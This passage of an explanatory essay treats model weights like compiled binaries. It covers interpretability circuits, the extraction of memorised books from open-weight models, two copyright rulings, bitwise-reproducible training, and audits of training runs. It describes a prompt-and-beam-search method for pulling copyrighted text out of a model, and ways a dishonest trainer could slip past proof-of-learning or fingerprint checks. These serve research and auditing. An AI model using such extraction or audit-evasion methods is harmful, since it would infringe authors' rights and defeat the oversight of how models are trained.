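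One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to detect the nesting in a long enough list. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this fault by reading the circuit, as an engineer hopes to find bugs by decompiling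 a binary.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the best models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

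*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This isn't true of ordinary models, where one weight can take part in many circuits. For those, another approach is to split the weights into parts that each do one small job. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that each part be as simple as possible, and that any given input need as few parts as possible.

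A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the idea. Suppose its weights are 2 and 1 in the first row, and 1 and 2 in the second. They are the sum of two simpler tables:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Part one | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Part two | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (3, 3), all of it from part one. For (1, −1), it outputs (1, −1), all from part two. Part one responds to what the inputs have in common and part two to how they differ, which isn't obvious from any of the four original weights.

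*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies a method of this kind to a small language model. Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls a model's weights "neural code". The method can split attention layers, which have been difficult for activation-based methods, into parts that typically span several attention heads. Braun and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change the model's algorithm. They consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, though they are extrapolating from a small model. A commenter in the paper's online discussion thinks the method would likely have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them on every token.

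### Is there a readable program to find?

Olah's case for treating weights like a binary depends only on splitting the activations into parts that people can understand separately, not on finding a short program. He would rather deal with a large program written as one giant function than one whose memory had no meaningful variables.

Sceptics doubt that reading the parts would add up to understanding the whole. One reason is Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons and the many particular facts a model has to store. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even if things go well, they expect the circuits for such tasks to be extremely large, so people may need automated tools to understand them.

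The addition network can't settle this, because researchers knew beforehand that a short rule for the task exists. Networks trained on a similar task, multiplication modulo a prime number, show how easily researchers can miss a readable program. These networks seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had looked for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. So 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5 (the same as 12 − 7). If the numbers go around the circle in this order, multiplying them means adding their exponents, and the network's weights show only a few frequencies, as they did for addition.

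A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. However, the researchers succeeded here because mathematicians had long known how to turn multiplication into addition, and nobody has comparable mathematics for telling a joke or summarising a contract.

Olah and the sceptics could both be right about large models. No one can keep all of an operating system's source code in mind either, and engineers look up the part they need. Researchers have only begun to produce something comparable for language models. Gao and colleagues' detailed explanations cover three tasks with two possible answers each, and Braun and colleagues interpreted parts of the graphs they drew for some prompts.

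## Books recovered from a model's weights

If the dataset is a model's source code, as Karpathy suggests, then decompiling the model means recovering its training data from the weights. Nobody can do this for most of the data, but a few books can be recovered almost completely.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and let it continue. They used beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely continuations at each step and drops the rest, so the result didn't depend on random sampling. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the researchers' program then inserted the next chapter's number. Otherwise the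 model worked only from its own output. The text scored 0.992 for similarity to the 304-page book, where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting.

### The probability of the next 50 tokens

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, and extraction means getting it to do so. To measure how much of a book a model has memorised, Cooper and colleagues take a passage of 100 tokens, use the first 50 as a prompt, and calculate the probability that the model continues with exactly the other 50:

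p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token in the continuation, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Nobody has to generate any text, since a single run over the passage gives all 50 numbers. The product is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token:

| Typical probability per token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
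| 87.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The researchers count a continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. They then move ten characters further into the book and repeat the calculation. For *The Great Gatsby*, this means testing about 27,000 passages. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation.

They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results range from nearly everything to nearly nothing:

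| Book | Coverage |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | below 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. The average extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, even though the model has memorised a few books, such as *1984*, from start to finish.

A continuation with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in a thousand tries. Counting only text that the model reproduces exactly at least half the time, coverage of *Harry Potter* is still 43.26%. Longer prompts also increase coverage. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, coverage of *Beloved* rises to nearly 80%, so the figures in the table are lower bounds.

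To check whether a good model could guess passages it had never seen, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every continuation in one of these books had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, which is a trillionth of the threshold.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Unseen books stay so far below 0.1% that this threshold must miss a lot of memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a separate threshold for each book. It was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any continuation in a later book by the same author, which the model couldn't have been trained on. They first removed quotations from older works, because *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison for *The Hunger Games*,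 repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

By this standard, the model has memorised over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but practically none of *Killer Instinct*. One comparison book per author is weak evidence that text just above the threshold was memorised. But when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, the three percentages fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

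Most of this text will never appear in an answer. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out word for word. A book can therefore be in the weights, in the sense that they make its text vastly more probable than comparable unseen text, even if no one could recover it in practice without already having a copy.

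The figures also depend on how long and how exact a match must be. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted continuations with a few small differences as well as exact ones. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, this raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Short matches, by contrast, overstate memorisation, because a model can also predict some text it has not seen. In the matched comparison, the same model correctly continued 7.54% of its training passages for 10 tokens, compared with about 1.8% of Wikipedia entries written after its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

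That error probably inflated the figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that commercial models, after fine-tuning on some books, reproduce up to 85–90% of others. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that the measure counts any match of five words. The prompts were detailed summaries that often contained phrases from the book. The models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a match anywhere in the book counted. Nobody ran the same procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine. So fine-tuning can bring out long memorised passages, but the percentages are not a reliable measure of how much memorised text it brings out.

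### What fits into 3.6 GB

A model doesn't have room for most of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much fits by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token was one of 2,048, all equally likely, so recording it takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, identifying it takes only one more bit, so the model must hold the other ten. The researchers added up the bits held across the whole dataset. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences of 64 tokens.

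Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At about four bytes of text per token, the comparison is:

- capacity: 8 × 10⁹ · 3.6 / 8 = 3.6 × 10⁹ bytes, or 3.6 GB
- training text: 15 × 10¹² · 4 = 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or 60 TB

The text is nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Compression would narrow the gap. Morris and colleagues give about 7 TB for the same data, less than four bits per token, which is closer to the size of well-compressed text. That is still more than 1,900 times the capacity.

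The calculation assumes that a figure measured on models with at most 20 million weights also holds for 8 billion. It also counts all of the capacity as room for text, although a working model needs some of it for grammar and its other abilities. However, Morris and colleagues treat 3.6 bits as a lower bound, because better training might fit more in. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of factual capacity, gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8.

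Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether a fixed figure exists. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 invented facts and found that the number of activations per token had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They think earlier researchers trained too briefly and didn't tune their settings enough. Their scaling result leaves out the table with a row of weights for each token, which grew along with the facts in their experiments, so the result doesn't show that a file of fixed size can hold unlimited text. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB, and no training method can make them hold more than that.

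The model is too small to hold a complete copy of the dataset, but it has plenty of room for individual books. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so 3.6 GB could hold about 13,000 books of that length even without compression. Capacity alone doesn't determine which parts of the dataset the model retains.

### Why some passages survive

Repetition is the best-supported explanation. Training reduces the average loss over all examples, and a stored passage takes up capacity once but lowers the loss every time it occurs in the data. A paragraph that occurs only once is therefore usually not worth storing, unlike a famous one that occurs on thousands of web pages. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

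The books show the same pattern. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025, from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that are widely quoted online. Phi 4, whose developer didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, could still continue parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but only where the book quotes well-known texts such as the King James Bible.

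Morris and colleagues tested the opposite case by training models on ordinary web text with duplicates removed. When the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from it correctly no more often than unseen passages, so the researchers attribute all the correct completions to general ability. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* objects that the passages treated as unseen may have included near-duplicates of the training text, and that a negative result from one extraction method doesn't rule out extraction by another. General ability still doesn't explain the *Harry Potter* text, because unseen novels score far lower.

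Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but their coverage of *The Alchemist* is 3.9% and 5.8%, against Llama's 49.1%. Newer Llama models also tend to memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices about data and training clearly matter, but companies rarely publish enough detail to show which ones. *Mimir* (2026) reports that the developers of a small model trained on permitted data audited it themselves and found no systematic reconstruction of long, distinctive passages, though stronger methods might find some.

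### A decompiler that needed the training log

In 2021, a programmer trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and claimed that his "decompiler" had recovered 59,993 of them exactly from the network. He argued that a model is a derivative work of its training data, just as a binary is a derivative work of its source code. He was arguing against GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant trained on other people's programs.

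The decompiler read both the weights and a log of weight changes that his training program had saved during its last pass through the images. For a unit in the first layer, the gradient for each weight is the value of the pixel it multiplies, times a number δ that is the same for the whole image. If three pixels have values 0, 0.5 and 1 and δ is 0.2, the gradients are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which is a darker copy of the picture. The log contained such a copy of every image.

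After a reader raised the problem, the programmer added a correction acknowledging that the logged gradients were enough to rebuild the dataset, so the decompiler neither proved nor disproved anything about the model. He still believes that the model is a derivative work. The sizes alone make recovery from the weights implausible. The network had about 26,000 weights, which take up 0.2 MB at eight bytes each, while the images take up 47 MB uncompressed. His mistake shows that a detailed training log can be as sensitive as the data itself.

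### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. They reached different answers, partly because the parties had asked them different questions.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and don't store particular texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

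The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November. It found that the lyrics were, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It held that this already counts as reproduction, and that giving the lyrics to a user is a further reproduction. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage from the reasoning that describes the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of evidence for books.

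OpenAI also relied on an exception in European copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted that the exception covers copying done to prepare a dataset but not the training itself, since memorised lyrics remain in the finished model and are not used for further analysis. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling stretches the legal meaning of reproduction to cover an accidental side effect of training. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells list the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

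A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on a lawsuit by Getty Images, a photo agency, against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which nobody may knowingly import or deal in. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty considered the model an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed its copyright if it had happened in the UK. Getty didn't claim that the model contained its photographs.

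The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can in principle be an infringing copy, but it must still be a copy. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, Getty's photographs had influenced the weights during training, but the weights held only learned patterns and features, never the images themselves. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal because the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists that appeal as pending too.

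The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. In the Munich case, the models reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while in London nobody argued that the weights stored any particular photograph. Neither ruling supports a general statement about models, because whether a model contains a copy varies from work to work. It is reasonable to say that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but not that it contains a copy of *Sandman Slim*. The difference matters most for open-weight models, since every download may distribute a copy of whatever the model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had 105,029 downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025. Meta could still argue that this distribution is fair use under American law.

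### Source text in binaries and in weights

A compiled binary keeps all of its source code's behaviour but almost none of the text, except for strings such as error messages. A model's weights keep a little of the training text word for word, but they hold no complete record of the rest, and there is no list of what they kept. All the tests on books start with a copy of the book, and failing to extract a passage doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Anyone who wants to know everything a model was trained on, such as an auditor, therefore needs the dataset, whether or not a software licence would count it as source code.

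## A training run that anyone can repeat bit for bit

Even an auditor who has the dataset can't tell from a file of weights whether the model was trained on it. Binaries raise the same problem. A company can publish harmless source code and distribute a binary compiled from something else, and few users would notice.

Software developers deal with this through reproducible builds, in which several people independently compile the same source with the same compiler and settings, then compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. If everyone gets the same hash as the distributed binary, that is strong evidence that the binary came from the published source. The source could still contain something harmful, but people can read it to check.

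Many builds fail this test at first for trivial reasons. The compiler writes the date or a folder name into the file, or the computer lists the source files in a different order. Developers can remove these differences one by one until the bytes match. Training has similar problems with order, but it also depends on arithmetic that gives different results on different machines.

### Rounding and the order of sums

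Computers usually train models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and every layer of a network contains many long sums. A graphics card (GPU) splits a sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in a pattern that varies with the hardware. An ordinary processor may add from one end to the other.

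Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe several other causes in *OPEN-1B*, a report on a language model whose training they designed to be repeatable. One is that hardware can compute a × b + c with one rounding at the end or with a rounding after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if only the final result is rounded, but 0 if the product 1.0201 is first rounded to 1.02. Ordinary compilers make this choice differently for different machines, so compiling the same training code for two machines can change the weights it produces.

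Averages can also differ, because a processor divides by the number of items while Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits of precision, 3 ÷ 3 is 1 but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers, below about 10⁻³⁸, with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

Setting a seed doesn't fix any of this. It doesn't even guarantee the same random choices, because each manufacturer supplies its own random generator, and the same seed gives a different sequence on each. Typical software for feeding data to a cluster also changes the data order when the number of GPUs changes.

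Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine with the same software. But two machines can each repeat their own results and still produce different results from one another. Bitwise reproducibility requires both machines to produce exactly the same bits.

### Open-1B

Gensyn, a company that develops systems for checking machine learning done on other people's computers, published Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, using six computers (nodes) with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The run took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems.

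Its arithmetic comes from RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which removes the differences by imposing one rule on all hardware:

| What normally varies | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Order of additions | One fixed order |
| Rounding in a × b + c | Always after each operation |
| Division in averages | Always multiplication by the same stored reciprocal |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Always replaced with zero |
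| Random numbers | Computed from the seed and a position in the sequence |
| Order of the training text | One numbered stream, whatever the number of GPUs |

RepOps has to limit every machine to what the least capable one supports. For example, it discards tiny numbers on all hardware because Apple's chips can't easily be made to keep them.

The seed determines which of four public collections supplies the next document and the order of documents within each collection. The software joins the documents and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 130 goes to GPU 34 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 10 if there are 24, but its text and training step stay the same. The method for turning a collection's name into a number also needed attention, because Python's built-in method gives a different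 number each time the program starts.

At every step, the cluster also computed hashes of the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state. Gensyn published these hashes, along with the complete dataset and a copy of the training state every 100 steps. To check a step, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step.
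2. It reconstructs the step's windows of text. In the main part of the run there are 1,152 of them, 24 for each GPU.
3. It computes the first GPU's gradient, then the second's, and so on.
4. It adds the eight gradients of each node in order, then adds the six node totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6), because the cluster grouped them that way.
5. It averages the result, updates the weights, and compares the new hashes with the published ones.

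A single wrong bit anywhere makes the last comparison fail. Gensyn restarted the run six times, each time going back to an earlier saved state and repeating some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. They don't report comparable results from audits on other kinds of hardware, although their auditing program supports Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

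### The price of matching bits

Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of their software with that of ordinary PyTorch, using the same architecture and data. The last column is calculated from their measurements:

| Software, on six nodes | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 |
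| RepOps, 8-bit, with hashing | 169,400 | 6.7 |

At PyTorch's speed, the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. The report gives a roughly fivefold overhead, but that figure compares 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit and leaves out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. On a single node at equal precision, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch. The gap is smaller on six nodes partly because the slow network between them limited PyTorch's speed, so a better network might widen it. But Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

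The slow software also affected the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size with public data. OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as many tokens, which wasn't feasible for Gensyn at this speed. Gensyn also used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and by the end of training the model's loss differed from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version by about 0.2. If the 8-bit model was the worse one, as seems likely, it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (by the geometric mean, since e⁻⁰·² is 0.82).

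Reproducibility also limits which training methods people can use. Developers often stabilise low-precision training by rounding numbers up or down at random, so that the errors cancel out on average. Open-1B would have needed a special random generator inside the optimizer for this, so its developers instead recalculated the scale for rounding the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the running time.

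### How much of the run anyone has checked

Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model. The published materials allow far more checking than weights and a description of the training would, but the claim needs some qualification.

A single person can't realistically check the whole run. If one H100 works at an eighth of the speed of a full node, replaying a typical step takes about 15 minutes and replaying all 80,957 steps takes nearly two and a half years. A laptop would be much slower. The published states are 100 steps apart, so checking a step halfway between two of them presumably requires replaying the 50 or so before it.

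Gensyn's solution is to divide the replay among many people. The published states split the run into 810 segments, so 810 people with an H100 each could replay everything in a day or two. There seems to be no public count of how many steps outsiders have checked. The count matters because a dishonest trainer could have altered a single step, and auditors who check 1,000 steps at random would have only a 1.2% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues describe the single hash at the end of the run as proof of how the model was trained, but it proves this only once people have replayed the steps behind it.

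Auditors also depend on Gensyn's software. The company published the training code, but the report's conclusion calls RepOps "proprietary". If RepOps did something undisclosed, it could do the same thing during training and the audit, and the hashes would still match. Developers who check software builds face a similar problem when only one closed compiler can produce the right bytes. An independent library that implemented the same rules and produced the same hashes would be much better evidence.

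Gensyn also has a financial interest in the result. Gensyn's *Verde* presents RepOps as part of a market in which anyone can rent out a computer for machine learning, and Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network that has its own digital token and relies on models producing bitwise-identical results. But the report's central claim would be unusually easy to refute if it were false, because a single mismatched step would disprove it. Others are pursuing the same idea, and *CertiSum* (2026) claims bitwise-identical training across platforms in a 4-bit number format.

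A complete audit would show that the published data and method produced these weights. It would expose behaviour planted with undisclosed data, but it would not find everything harmful in the 400 billion tokens, which nobody has read. People disagree separately about whether a developer has to publish the data for a model to count as free software.

### Checking a sample of the steps

Earlier methods of verifying training accepted approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate states and a verifier repeats some of the training between them, starting with the stretches where the weights changed most. The verifier's hardware may round differently, so the comparison has to allow a margin of error.

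A dishonest trainer can use that margin. If each stretch may be off by 0.001, pushing a weight that far in the same direction in each of 1,000 stretches moves it by 1 without failing a comparison. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites work showing that proof-of-learning can be forged because of these hardware errors. The paper looks for extra information that the trainer could give the auditor to remove the effects of different hardware.

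Another solution is to use the same hardware. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did all the work. The company saves the complete training state every few steps and commits to a chain of hashes covering all its records. The auditor chooses steps at random only after this, so the company can't correct only those steps. The auditor then loads the nearest earlier state, repeats the training from there and requires an exact match.

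The researchers replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. In these runs, training changed only an adapter. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the company, but reproducibility adds much less overhead than it does for Open-1B. For a model with 7 billion weights, the deterministic settings and record-keeping added between 13% and 50% to the training time, depending on the length of the texts. So most of Open-1B's overhead probably comes from getting identical results on different kinds of hardware, though its software is also less optimised than PyTorch.

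Checking a sample can miss things. If k of N steps are faulty and the auditor picks s steps at random, the probability of picking at least one faulty step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and 10 picks, this gives 5% for one faulty step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The auditor does somewhat better in practice, because replaying a chosen step often means repeating the steps before it too. In one of the researchers' calculations with five faulty steps, this raised the chance of covering at least one from 23% to 55%.

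Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favoring steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights when choosing which to check. When the company had secretly quadrupled the step size, this cut the time for an audit by 49% or 67%, depending on the number of faulty steps. Skipped updates didn't stand out in the same way, and the method took 38% longer than picking steps at random. The researchers chose the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were faulty, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

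They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run in which they had planted three faults. The auditor picked ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and then rejected step 35. The company had recorded a weight change of size zero at that step, but the replay gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of this work to the trainer's own computers. Its software takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays about 1% of the updates while training continues. An outsider needs to check only the record this produces. The trainer doesn't have to reveal the training method, and the record can be used to test whether a particular text, such as a benchmark question, was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion weights, the software increased training time by at most 19%.

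The fingerprint multiplies the weights by fixed directions, which is much faster than hashing them all. Suppose two weights are 2 and 1 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Changing only the first weight to 2.8 visibly changes the fingerprint to 2.48. To keep it at 2, the trainer would also have to change the second weight to 0.4. With large tables of weights and many directions, a hidden change has to involve many weights. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint, and their check caught every version they report.

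Their approach is less likely to catch a trainer who can do the damage in a few updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single false update goes undetected 99% of the time, 100 false updates all go undetected 37% of the time, and 500 do so less than 1% of the time. Their tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. Another weakness is that the trainer's own computer produces the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or modify the obfuscated program that signs it, but as with the protected image classifiers, obfuscation only makes copying or modifying the program harder. They describe a cryptographic alternative that would avoid the assumption, but use the obfuscated program because it is faster.

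### When a rebuild is only close

Most published models with open data can be rebuilt only approximately. This is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a method produces a good model. Xia and colleagues trained each of two models with both ordinary software and deterministic software, which rounds differently. The share of next tokens predicted correctly differed by at most 0.011 percentage points between the two versions of each model.

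Small differences can grow, however. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with one-bit weights, used fixed seeds, but reruns of the same setup still differed in loss by up to about 0.02. Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by about that much over the last quarter of its training. In some less stable runs, rounding could determine whether training got stuck.

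Changing the seed makes a larger difference, because training then starts from different weights and usually uses the data in a different order. In the line-fitting example, a different starting weight alone changed the cubic's value at x = 3. Researchers can study this in language models by running one training recipe with several seeds, as the PolyPythias project did in 2025. A property that appears with every seed probably comes from the recipe, but researchers shouldn't treat a property that appears with only one seed as a general result of that recipe.

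Two C compilers can produce different bytes from the same source, but this normally does no harm, because the source defines what both binaries must do. Two training runs have no such standard for inputs outside their training examples. If one model approves a new loan application and the other rejects it, the data and training recipe may not determine which is right. An auditor who repeats a training run and gets a close but inexact match can't tell from the weights whether the difference came from rounding or from a deliberate change.

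### Getting the same answer twice

Repeating inference is much easier than repeating training, because the weights are already fixed. But a hosted model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the runtime always picks the token with the highest score.

Servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch can change how the GPU divides up its sums, so the scores for one user's text can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have scores of 5.0001 and 5.0000, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures this variation in the probabilities, for several models and batch sizes on four kinds of Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Comparing only the final texts would miss small changes that did not affect the chosen token.

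Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Both versions of the sum with 100,000,000 give 1. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents a runtime that rounds a model's weights to integers once and then computes only with integers, using lookup tables for functions such as exponentials. The runtime can therefore split the work among any number of processor cores without changing the result. Open-1B's training uses the same property in places, such as when it adds up part of the attention gradient in 64-bit integers.

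Karim ran a Qwen model with half a billion weights on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, and the scores for a 512-token text had the same hash on both. Three machines together ran GLM-4.5-Air, whose 107 billion weights were too large for the memory of any one of them at this precision. Their result matched that of a single computer that read parts of the model from disk as needed.

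These results are exact for the integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. On the 512-token text, the integer and floating-point versions ranked the same token first in 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. Karim doesn't claim that the method is faster. So far, he has shown matching results between a CPU and a GPU only for a single matrix multiplication. The preprint comes from Karim's company, Pelloran, and doesn't include the instructions outsiders would need to repeat the tests, which are planned for a later release.

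On Gensyn's blog, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a system for repeatable inference that supports more than 40 open models. They suggest using it to find out whether a change in a model's test score comes from the model or the software around it. It could also help a customer who suspects that a provider is running a smaller model than the one the customer pays for. The customer could rerun the request on the promised weights and compare the outputs bit for bit, but would need access to the weights and enough hardware to run them. A match would show which model produced the answer, but not how that model was trained.

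## Debian's dispute over what counts as a model's source code

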